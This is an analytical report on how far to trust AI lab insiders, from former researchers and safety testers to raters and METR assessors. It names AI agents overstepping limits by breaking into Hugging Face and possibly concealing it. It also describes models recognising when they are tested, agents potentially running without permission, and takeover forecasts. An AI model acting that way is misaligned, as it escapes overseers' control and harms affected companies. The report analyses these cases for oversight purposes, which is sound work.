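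Dwyer's answer was better than Menin acknowledged, because anyone who thinks a 1% chance of catastrophe is too high doesn't need to know whether the real figure is 10%. But Dwyer also said that nobody should train a model without an extremely strong case that people can keep it under control. A month earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had doubted that any lab could do this at full speed for much longer. A council member could therefore have asked to see the case for the model OpenAI started training in August.

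The former researchers did give numbers. Coxon thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", and Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". These figures are hard to compare with each other or with Hubinger's. Coxon was describing the current path and set no deadline. Hubinger was estimating the chance that everyone dies within ten years, which is worse than losing control and could be less likely for that reason. None of the three numbers is based on a measurement, so the companies' failure to produce one doesn't show that they are hiding it.

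### What kind of evidence did the researchers give?

The table sorts the main statements into the four kinds of claim from the opening section. All come from the hearing except Coxon's charge of irresponsibility, which is from his September post.

| Witness | Statement | Kind of claim | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI writes most of the code, and "people do not check it that carefully anymore" | Account of practice | Review records from several teams |
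| Coxon | Neither company "is acting responsibly" | Judgement of adequacy | Agree on a standard, then compare conduct with it |
| Coxon | Loss of control is "more likely than not" | Forecast | Wait |
| Kokotajlo | "It took days for OpenAI to find out" that its agents had broken into Hugging Face | Observation, at second hand | OpenAI's logs |
| Kokotajlo | The ability to notice misalignment is "already quite poor" | Judgement of adequacy | Plant known faults in models and count how many the tests catch |
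| Kokotajlo | That ability is "set to get much worse" | Forecast | Repeat the exercise on later models |
| Turner | He sent Hassabis 25 pages of proposals | Observation | The email |
| Turner | Two policy executives "never finished evaluating it" | Observation, perhaps at second hand | Ask the two executives |
| Turner | The chance of an AI takeover is "roughly one in three" | Forecast | Wait |

The remark about code is probably the most useful thing in the table. Coxon, who worked at Anthropic until September, was describing a habit that leaves records. A company can look up who approved a change and how long the review took, and count the faults that got through. If he was wrong, Anthropic and OpenAI could show it without revealing secrets about their models.

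Anthropic acknowledged the large share of AI-written code in its prospectus, which supports the first half of what Coxon said. On the second half, the company warned only that human review might fall behind, while Coxon said that people were already checking less carefully. Google DeepMind's finding that humans were still involved in 88% of code changes doesn't contradict him, because he hasn't worked there and a person can steer an AI without reading much of what it writes. Still, his own experience was in pretraining, and he was generalising to thousands of people in other teams.

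Coxon also told Axios that models now know when someone is testing them and think about it, and that this is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". An outside assessor could check this claim if a lab shared the transcripts of its models' reasoning.

Kokotajlo, by contrast, had left OpenAI about two years before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) makes clear that he was citing what OpenAI had disclosed. A council member who treated him as a second witness to the break-in would therefore have counted OpenAI's account twice. He was more valuable as an expert. He argued that AI research is more like psychology than engineering, because companies train their systems instead of designing them, and that this makes it easy to mistake a patch for a solution. He could have made that argument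 without ever having worked at OpenAI, and it has to be judged on its merits.

Turner had the best first-hand material, and even he went slightly beyond it. In his essay he wrote that the senior policy staff never got back to him. At the hearing he named them as Allan Dafoe and Owen Larter and said that they never finished evaluating the proposal. He observed their silence but, unless somebody told him, may have inferred that they hadn't finished. They could have read the 25 pages, advised against them and chosen not to tell him. Witnesses make a committee's job much easier when they mark their guesses, as Turner did more carefully in the essay when he wrote that he was "comfortable guessing" that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, never threatened to resign over the deal.

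### Can researchers judge how much AI speeds up their work?

Coxon told the council that near the end of his time at Anthropic he was trying to "automate" himself, and that he thought AI was almost good enough. Policymakers hear a lot of claims like this, and they matter because a lab whose models do most of its research could advance very quickly. But the best-known experiment on the question suggests that people can be badly wrong about how good AI is at their own work.

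METR, the testing organisation that later took part in OpenAI's pilot for outside assessors, ran the experiment between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

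The programmers expected that being allowed to use AI would cut their average time per task by 24%. After the study, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, allowing AI increased their average time by 19%.

The times in the study came from the programmers' own reports for each task. The programmers could apparently tell how long a task took, but they misjudged how long it would have taken under the other condition. They had no way to observe this, since nobody can do the same task for the first time twice. Researchers at frontier labs can't observe it in their own work either, however well they know the models.

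The slowdown finding itself is now dated. The tools were early, the estimate was imprecise (anything from 2% to 39% slower was plausible), and fewer than half of the programmers had used Cursor before. METR began another study in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning group 18% less time with AI and the new group 4% less, though both ranges of uncertainty included no effect.

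METR doesn't trust those numbers because the experiment was missing many of the people and tasks for which AI helps most. By then, many programmers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their tasks without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably kept some away too. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One admitted to avoiding jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours alone. METR thinks the real speed-up was likely larger than it measured, and that programmers were getting more from AI in early 2026 than a year before.

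As experiments get harder to run, organisations turn to surveys. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. Respondents also estimated how much more valuable their work had become, and the median was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

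Both answers can be honest. A researcher might spend a 40-hour week using AI on two jobs. One is an important experiment that takes 30 hours instead of 40, and the other is a dashboard that takes 10 hours instead of 80. She has done 120 hours' work in 40, so she is three times as fast. But without AI she would have skipped the dashboard and still finished the experiment that week. If hardly anyone looks at the dashboard, her week was worth about the same as it would have been without AI.

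Even the lower figures may be too high. METR examined seven people who had reported gains in value of ten times or more on at least two questions. It found public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, but they knew about the 2025 experiment and may have corrected for it, or overcorrected. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may not be typical.

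Anthropic has surveyed its own staff to track how much its models help with research. The surveys in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, according to METR, and the one for Mythos was a Slack poll of 130 people. A survey of fewer than 20 people leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a lab asked 19 randomly chosen employees whether a model could replace a junior colleague, and all 19 said no, around 15% of the whole staff could still say yes.

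The wording of the question may matter more than the numbers. METR guesses that Anthropic's respondents consider the tasks they do now and estimate how long those would take without AI, which is the same calculation that made the imaginary researcher three times as fast. METR recommends asking about value instead, and asking managers or people who study productivity, because they may be less biased than the people doing the work. That seems right for questions about how much AI helps, but the people doing the work are still the right ones to ask whether they read the code before it runs.

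### Do insiders forecast better than outsiders?

Before the results of the 2025 experiment were in, Becker and colleagues also described the study to machine-learning experts, some of whom worked at frontier labs, and to economists, and asked them to predict the outcome. The machine-learning experts predicted that AI would cut the time by 38%, and the economists predicted 39%. Both groups were off by nearly 60 percentage points. The programmers, who had expected a 24% cut, were off by 43 points.

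Knowing how the models worked gave the machine-learning group almost no advantage over the economists. The group also included academics, so its lab employees may have done better or worse than the average. The result comes from only one question, about tools that surprised nearly everyone.

A proper test would ask lab staff, academics and trained forecasters many questions about what will happen by set dates, and score the answers once the outcomes are known. A common method is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an insider gives an event an 80% chance and an outsider gives it 50%. The outsider scores 0.25 either way, while the insider scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Because a good forecaster can score badly on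 a single question, it takes dozens to tell skill from luck.

Insiders will probably predict the next few months more accurately than outsiders, because they may already have seen the answer, such as the test scores of an unreleased model. But if inside information amounts to a head start of a few months, as Shlegeris estimated, it should help much less in predicting what happens in 2035.

Scoring rules can't help with the forecasts that get the most attention. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score Hubinger's forecast, and if it survives the decade, that will be consistent with his estimate of a risk just over 10%. But his estimate can be compared with other researchers' opinions. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and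 10% in answer to a question about losing control of advanced systems, according to Nolan. Hubinger's figure is close to the second. The comparison is rough, because he was speaking four years later and only about the next ten years, but it doesn't suggest that people inside the labs have seen something that would make other researchers' estimates look absurd.

### Who chooses to work at a lab

Even if lab staff were far more worried than other researchers, that wouldn't show that they had learned something alarming at work. People who expect AI to become very powerful have more reason to join a company trying to build it, whether to profit from it, shape it or make it safe, so many of them will have held their views before they joined.

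This effect can be large. Imagine 1,000 AI researchers, of whom 200 expect superintelligence within ten years and 800 don't. Suppose 30% of the believers and 5% of the sceptics take jobs at frontier labs. The labs then employ 60 believers and 40 sceptics. A survey would find that 60% of lab researchers expect superintelligence soon, compared with 20% of the profession. A newspaper might report that those closest to the technology are the most convinced, even though working at a lab changed nobody's mind.

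The believers' agreement with one another is weaker evidence than it looks, because the labs partly selected for it. The believers may still be right, and they may have joined because they understood the evidence sooner than their colleagues did.

Selection also works in the other direction. Some people refuse to work on the technology because they think it is too dangerous, and others leave, as Coxon, a very worried researcher, left Anthropic in September. Surveys of current staff miss both groups. The two selection effects push the level of worry among staff in opposite directions, though both could raise the share who are excited about what AI will do.

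Marks says that senior staff are more concerned, which could be due to learning or selection. Senior people see more, so perhaps they have learned something that juniors haven't. But many of them joined when advanced AI seemed distant, and they may have needed a strong belief in it to want the job. To separate the explanations, a lab could ask recruits for their forecasts on the day they start and again a year later, and put the same questions to people who turned down an offer. If only the recruits' views changed, something inside the company probably changed them. Some lab employees Shlegeris knows did change their views, which is a reason to think such a study would find something.

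The same problem affects who speaks in public. On 5 October the council heard from three researchers who had quit and four people whom companies had chosen to represent them. Researchers who are somewhat worried but still work at the labs are probably much more common than either group, and neither panel included them. The more than 1,300 lab employees who signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development come closer to that group, but they are also self-selected. At least that many employees share the concern, but the letter isn't evidence of what the colleagues who didn't sign think.

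## What do safety staff know?

Safety staff know how a lab tested a model, how long the testers had and what they advised afterwards. But because someone else decides on the release, safety staff often don't know why a model came out when it did.

### From the test plan to the release decision

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is a useful example, because some staff complained about the testing and the company replied in detail.

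An evaluation starts with a plan that sets out which dangers to test for, how to test for them and what result should delay the release. Safety staff normally write the plan but rarely choose the launch date. According to the Sun Journal, an OpenAI representative said he realised that the timing for GPT-4o would be tight and raised it in April with company leaders, including Mira Murati. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

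The team held dry runs in the weeks before the launch so it could start as soon as the finished model arrived. It lined up people in different cities to run tests, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also gave advance warning to the company's Safety Advisory Group, which was new at the time and receives a scorecard of a model's risks.

The tests had to fit into one week, and some staff complained. A representative said the team had the full support of top executives. These accounts can both be true, because executives can support a team in every other way and still not delay the launch. The testers know at least as well as anyone in the company which tests they ran, which they cut short and what the model did.

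A short test is most worrying when the dangerous behaviour is rare. If a model does something dangerous once in every 100 attempts on average, a test of 40 attempts will miss it about two times in three, and a test of 300 will miss it about one time in twenty. But a computer may be able to make 300 attempts overnight, so a test that takes fewer days isn't always weaker. Time matters more when the test depends on people, such as an expert trying to get past the model's safeguards by talking to it.

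After safety staff write up their results and advice, they see less of what happens. They know what they wrote, but perhaps not how much of it reached the scorecard, what else the leaders discussed or which argument persuaded them. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, later testified that OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before a Google event that the company knew might upstage its launch. A tester could reasonably suspect that this was why the team got only a week to test the model, but only the people who chose the date could confirm it.

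Testers may also not know what happened to the faults they found. If engineers retrain a model to remove a fault, the original test result describes a version that the company never released, and someone has to repeat the test to find out whether the fix worked. A tester who has since left may believe the fault is still there. Similarly, nobody told Alex Turner what became of his proposals about Google's Pentagon contract.

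Complaints about time continued in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days, sometimes less than a week, to examine its most powerful models. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, testers had six months to examine GPT-4. The word "reckless" in the title came from a current tester. When a reporter asked about the story, OpenAI pointed to its newly updated Preparedness Framework.

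The figure for GPT-4 is consistent with the seven-month gap between the model's pretraining and release. The company's test logs could show how many days of testing later models got. It is harder to say whether the change was reckless, because that depends on how much of the work the testers had automated by then and how dangerous the new models were.

### The GPT-4 test in India

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, helped organise an open letter from current and former lab employees. Platformer wrote that the employees had revealed disappointingly little. In the New York Times's report on the group, it found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo, who said some colleagues thought Microsoft had added a new GPT-4 model to Bing before testing it properly, which Microsoft denied.

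This was weak evidence, since a former employee of one company was reporting what his colleagues believed about another. But the claim turned out to be largely right. In April 2026 the New Yorker reported that Microsoft had quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022, without clearance from the Deployment Safety Board that it and OpenAI had set up to review models before release. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. A Microsoft spokesman had told the New York Times that GPT-4 was not involved, but the company later confirmed that it was, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

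Microsoft has confirmed only which model it used, so the evidence that the board never approved the test still comes from the New Yorker's interviews and documents. Microsoft has written that the board's review process dates from 2021 and that GPT-4 went through it. Both accounts may be true if the board reviewed GPT-4 after the Indian test and before the public release.

In November 2022, a user in India posted on a forum about the chatbot's odd behaviour. Fortune (2023) reported the post after the same chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. A Microsoft spokesperson said at the time that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models", according to Semafor. Users could see how the chatbot behaved, but only insiders knew which model it was and whether a safety board had approved it.

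Not every insider knew about the test, however. According to Madhyamam's summary of the New Yorker article, Tasha McCauley, another OpenAI director at the time, learned of it informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it. The researcher Jacob Hilton said the episode was "kind of completely ignored".

### The Senate hearing of September 2024

Toner described the Indian test under oath on 17 September 2024, before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal. The other witnesses were William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists no witness who still worked for any of those three companies.

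Senator Josh Hawley asked Toner about her earlier charge that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. She replied that one process she had in mind was the Deployment Safety Board (Hendrix, 2024). Naming a specific process makes the charge easier to check, because investigators could compare what Altman told directors about the Deployment Safety Board with its records.

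Hawley then read out Altman's assurance to Congress that before releasing any new system, OpenAI tests it extensively, brings in outside experts and puts safety monitoring in place. He asked whether this was accurate. Toner said that the company could be accurately described that way, and that the question was "how much is enough?" The assurance could be true even if the testing was inadequate.

When Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough, Toner said it depended on how fast its research progressed. She had serious concerns if OpenAI's most aggressive predictions were right, and somewhat milder ones if they were wrong.

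Saunders spent three years on OpenAI's alignment team, which became the Superalignment team, and resigned in February 2024. His most checkable claim, in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), was that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He could have known about his own access first-hand, and he may have inferred the rest from how many colleagues had similar permissions. OpenAI's access records from those years would show whether he was right. He did not say that anyone had stolen a model.

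Saunders also said that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" when testing for dangerous abilities. He gave no example in his statement. Toner cited GPT-4o as an example at the same hearing, but Saunders had left OpenAI about three months before its launch, so he must have been thinking of earlier cases or relying on other people's accounts.

He also warned that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI announced o1 seven months after he resigned and a few days before the hearing, so he was presumably repeating what the company had published.

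Saunders testified that his old team, Superalignment, no longer existed, and that its leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get resources. Harris testified that two Meta teams he had served on, civic integrity and responsible AI, no longer existed either. Outsiders can usually find out whether a company has closed a team, but it is harder for them to tell whether the team was short of resources, because most teams think they are. A record of how much computing power Superalignment asked for and how much it got would help outsiders judge its case.

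Mitchell described how safety work competes for attention at a company that rewards launches. At Google, she decided that ethical practices would do better if she could turn them into launches too. She and her colleagues introduced model cards, which document what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Her account suggests that policymakers could ask safety staff at any lab whether anyone gets promoted for delaying a release.

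### The Tumbler Ridge account

Safety staff also monitor how people use a model after its release. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen OpenAI employees had discussed in June 2025 whether to alert Canadian police to her ChatGPT conversations, which described gun violence. OpenAI confirmed that it had considered alerting the police, according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*.

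Accounts of the Journal's story differ on who decided against calling the police. Management made the decision according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, but the group of staff did according to Fortune (2026). The difference matters because executives ignored their experts in the first version, whereas in the second the experts made a hard call that turned out badly.

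Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had flagged the account and human reviewers had then examined it (O'Leary, 2026). She said the reviewers found no "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for telling the police, so the company banned the account without telling them. She added that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police under its current rules, which allow for the possibility that a dangerous user never mentions a target, a method or a time.

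That is almost an admission that anyone who wanted to call the police was right, though not that OpenAI broke its own rules in June 2025. O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", so the company had apparently begun to loosen the old ones before the attack.

In September 2026, people who had been at the school filed thirty more lawsuits. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI's investigators judged the conversations a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police. The plaintiffs say the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. One complaint makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but has no first-hand knowledge of it.

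Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. He said the investigators report to him and that public relations played no part.

The investigators would know what they recommended, and an email or case file could prove it. If they heard only from a manager that their advice had been rejected, they would have no direct knowledge of who made the decision or why.

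Some of the evidence should soon be public. On 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California ordered the release of the attacker's chat logs on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The logs can help show whether the conversations looked like a credible threat in June 2025, but they won't show who at OpenAI made the decision. To judge the reviewers fairly, readers will have to set aside anything from her second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the attack.

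### How the claims have held up

| Claim | Basis | Company's reply | What is confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval (Kokotajlo and Toner, 2024) | Kokotajlo cited colleagues' beliefs; Toner was a director but cited public reports | Microsoft denied using GPT-4 | Microsoft later confirmed using GPT-4, but not that approval was missing |
| Testers had too little time with GPT-4o (OpenAI staff, 2024) | Work on the launch | The team had dry runs, a fallback and executives' support | OpenAI agreed that timing was tight, not that the tests were inadequate |
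| Hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4 (Saunders, 2024) | Three years at OpenAI | No OpenAI witness at the hearing | Unconfirmed; OpenAI has since restricted staff access, which fits the claim |
| OpenAI "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" (Saunders, 2024) | The same, with no example given | No OpenAI witness at the hearing | Disputed; no agreed standard of rigor |
| AGI could plausibly arrive in three years (Saunders, 2024) | Recent progress, including o1 | No OpenAI witness at the hearing | The three years end in September 2027 |
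| Testing time fell from months to days (unnamed testers, 2025) | Their own work | OpenAI pointed to its new framework | GPT-4's timeline fits; later test dates are unconfirmed |
| Staff discussed alerting police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker (press reports, 2026) | Accounts of internal discussions | OpenAI agreed that it had considered this | Confirmed |
| Public relations executives overruled the investigators (plaintiffs, 2026) | "Information and belief" | OpenAI denied it | Unresolved |

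Claims about specific events have held up best. Microsoft did use GPT-4 in India, OpenAI staff did debate whether to call the police, and even the company's representative thought the GPT-4o schedule was tight. Claims about who made a decision and why are still disputed. Most judgements about whether testing was adequate are also disputed, because the two sides have never agreed on what would be adequate.

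Kokotajlo's claim about Microsoft was mostly true, even though it had a poor basis. Second-hand claims like his are worth following up with someone who has direct knowledge, even when they don't justify action alone. Microsoft's denial was wrong, which is a reason to check the other denials in the table. Microsoft's error doesn't show that Kwon's denial is false, since he works for a different company and was talking about a different decision.

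These published cases aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often safety staff are right. A tester who raises an alarm and then finds that she misread the log, or whose manager fixes the problem, has little reason to call a newspaper. Reporters also tend to print claims they can support, which probably makes the published claims more accurate than the rest.

People look back for warnings after a disaster, which distorts the sample in another way. Suppose a lab's reviewers worried about 500 accounts in a year, and one of those users went on to kill someone. The public would hear only about that account, and the reviewers would seem to have foreseen the attack, though they had been just as worried about 499 people who killed no one. It might still have been right to report all 500. But nobody can tell how well a reviewer's worry predicts an attack without knowing about the other 499.

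### Are safety staff too quick to raise the alarm?

Labs hire safety staff to find faults, so we should expect them to find some. If a tester objects to every release, an objection to the next one gives a committee no reason to worry about it more than the others. The objection would be much stronger evidence of a problem if the tester had cleared nine models before objecting to the tenth. Labs could use their records of past advice to report how often each tester objects.

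Safety staff can also underestimate risks, and OpenAI's did so badly if the allegations in one lawsuit are true. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes the suit, in which a woman identified as Jane Doe alleges that OpenAI deactivated a man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that a human safety team reviewed it the next day and restored it. The account included a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and named people he was targeting. He was later arrested and faced felony charges, including communicating bomb threats.

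Specialists may also overrate the importance of their own field. Someone who has spent years studying how AI could escape human control will probably rate that danger higher than a colleague in sales does. This is a good reason to discount a safety researcher's forecasts somewhat, but not to doubt their observations. Saunders's opinions about AGI, for example, had no effect on whether OpenAI's access controls worked. Colleagues in other departments are biased too, because their success depends on the product coming out. Safety staff may share that bias if they own stock in the company.

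Grievances are a more serious problem. Blumenthal said that all four of his witnesses had left AI companies over safety concerns, and people who have lost an argument have a motive to make the winners look bad. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that companies sometimes dismiss a source as a disgruntled employee. Its writer, a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers, replies that most go to the press as a last resort. They usually raise the problem informally first, often more than once, and nearly all then try an official channel.

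That is one reporter's experience, and it covers only people who eventually went to a reporter. But it suggests that policymakers can check whether a complaint came before a quarrel by asking for the earliest email about it, since complaints inside a company are often recorded in emails. If a tester objected to a safety test in March and fell out with her manager in June, the quarrel can't be the reason she objected. A first written complaint from July would deserve more suspicion.

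Readers judging testimony can also look at whether witnesses volunteer facts that don't suit them. Toner, who had lost her seat on OpenAI's board after trying to remove Altman, agreed that his description of the company's safety work could be accurate. Harris had complained that technology companies were cutting their safety teams. When Blumenthal asked whether all of them had, Harris told the senator he wouldn't like the answer, and said that TikTok had been hiring many of the people the others let go.

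## What do contractors and outside assessors know?

Some people with inside knowledge of a lab have never been employed by it, including most data workers and all outside assessors. A data worker may not even know which model she is working on, while an assessor may be able to question the people who built it.

### What data workers see

Work usually reaches data workers through a chain of companies. A lab decides what it wants a model to learn and writes guidelines. A supplier recruits people, divides the work into small tasks and checks how fast and how well they work. In a typical task, the worker sees a prompt and two answers and picks the answer that follows the guidelines better. The ratings go back to the lab, which may use them to measure a model, or to train a second model that predicts human ratings and scores the first model's answers during reinforcement learning.

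Many of the people who rate Google's Gemini models work for GlobalLogic, which belongs to the Japanese company Hitachi. Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, hired many of its "AI tutors" directly.

Data workers know their rating guidelines well and notice when they change. They also read whatever turns up in their queue, including violent or sexual material and users' private information. They rarely learn what the lab did with their ratings or how the finished model behaves.

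The disclosures about Gemini show what raters can and can't vouch for. In December 2024 TechCrunch reported a change in the guidelines for GlobalLogic's raters. They had been told to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, such as coding or maths, but were now told to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the knowledge. In September 2025 the rater Rachael Sawyer told the Guardian that Gemini had previously not been allowed to use racial slurs at all, but that since February it could repeat a slur if the user had typed it first.

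Google replied that its policy on generating hate speech had not changed, which doesn't contradict Sawyer, because she was talking about repeating slurs. The Guardian also noted that Google had added exceptions to its public rules on AI use in December 2024. Sawyer was a good witness to what the guidelines told her to do, but a rater is badly placed to know whether Gemini went on to repeat more slurs. Nor could any rater check Google's statement that ratings are one of many data points and don't directly affect its models.

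For a September 2025 report, Business Insider spoke to more than 30 current and former xAI workers. Twelve said they had come across sexually explicit material, in some cases including users' requests for sexual content involving children. The reporters confirmed that several such written requests existed. In January 2026 authorities in California and Britain opened investigations after xAI's chatbot, Grok, produced sexualised images of real people. The workers' worries looked better founded after that, though they had mostly seen what users requested rather than what the model produced.

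Claims about careless file handling are the easiest to confirm. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI, a large supplier, had left thousands of pages of project documents for clients including Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Some were manuals that Google had marked confidential, and others contained contractors' personal details. Scale switched off public sharing and said it was investigating. The reporters could open the files themselves, so they didn't need to rely on a worker's account.

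In early 2026 two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, reported that workers in Nairobi were labelling intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses. Meta acknowledged that contractors sometimes review what people share with its AI assistant. The workers could describe the footage, but probably not what its owners had agreed to.

Data workers can also get a badly distorted idea of how common something is, because someone else chooses what they review. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day, of which 1,000 contain violent threats. A filter catches 900 of those and also flags 900 harmless conversations by mistake. Half of the flagged conversations that workers review will contain threats, compared with one in a thousand overall. The workers could truthfully say that half of the conversations they read contained threats, and a newspaper could easily turn that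 into a false claim about the chatbot's users.

A committee could ask a data worker for the old and new versions of a guideline and the date it changed, though data workers are often in a weaker legal position than employees. The committee would then have to ask the lab how the change affected the model.

### The Frontier Risk Report

Outside assessors usually start with the model and often see little else. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) tested it for 10 business days through an API, the kind of connection software developers use. METR used five tasks to judge how much the model might speed up AI research. It took no payment. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final version. METR said the work wasn't meant to check whether Anthropic was following its own policies. A tester on that project could tell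 a regulator a lot about how the model did on the five tasks but little about the company.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. It examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission, and how hard they would be to stop. The assessment covered each company's internal use of AI instead of a single product, so METR can repeat it whether or not a release is due.

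Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the notes a model writes as it works through a problem. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. Some told METR privately about incidents, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Separately, a METR researcher spent three weeks working inside Anthropic to test how it monitors its agents.

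METR could check some of this itself, by running a model to see whether the company had overstated or understated what it could do. But METR also relied on statements from the companies, for example that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look readable. When METR repeats a statement like that, a regulator still has only the company's word for it.

METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public details METR could publish. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR considers this an improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit some reports for approval.

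METR also acknowledged the pilot's weaknesses. Any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its information. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were cut without a note. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

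The agreement allowed companies to leave without being named, which makes the list of participants hard to interpret. A company with something to hide could have joined, seen where the questions were going, and left without readers ever knowing it had taken part, though nothing suggests that this happened.

METR's decision not to compare the companies publicly is a bigger loss. Almost every other insider knows one lab well and the rest by rumour. METR's staff had tested models from four labs and asked all four about their monitoring in the same few weeks, so they were unusually well placed to say which company was doing worst. Companies might well have refused to take part in a ranking, so METR may have had to give up the comparison to get the information.

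### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, METR and OpenAI agreed on an investigation of the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They were due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, bringing the total to six days. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

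The agreement limited them to seven questions, such as which models took part, what instructions the agents had and whether they tried to conceal what they did. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour.

OpenAI also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. It had said publicly that related behaviour began in training in May and that agents continued to compromise its systems after 13 July, but the investigators could not look into either. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, or the quality of the company's investigation and planned fixes. They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

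Within those limits, the investigators got a lot of material, and it improved over time. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can miss agents that did something nobody thought to look for. After the investigators described the gaps in their draft reports, OpenAI supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300.

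They tested whether the new set was complete by picking 100 random messages that the agents had sent one another and trying to find the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. The messages also came from OpenAI, so the check wasn't fully independent, but it was much better than accepting an assurance that nothing was missing.

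The investigators first thought that a recurring word in the messages referred to a phase of a project, but on their third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent. If they had stopped after the two days originally planned, they would presumably have published the mistake.

The investigators never got to run the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could request data from OpenAI's systems but not retrieve it themselves.

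OpenAI could redact anything non-public from the published report except the general scope and terms. The private version quoted agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed thirty of those quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's feedback. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report noted.

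### Can invited investigators be independent?

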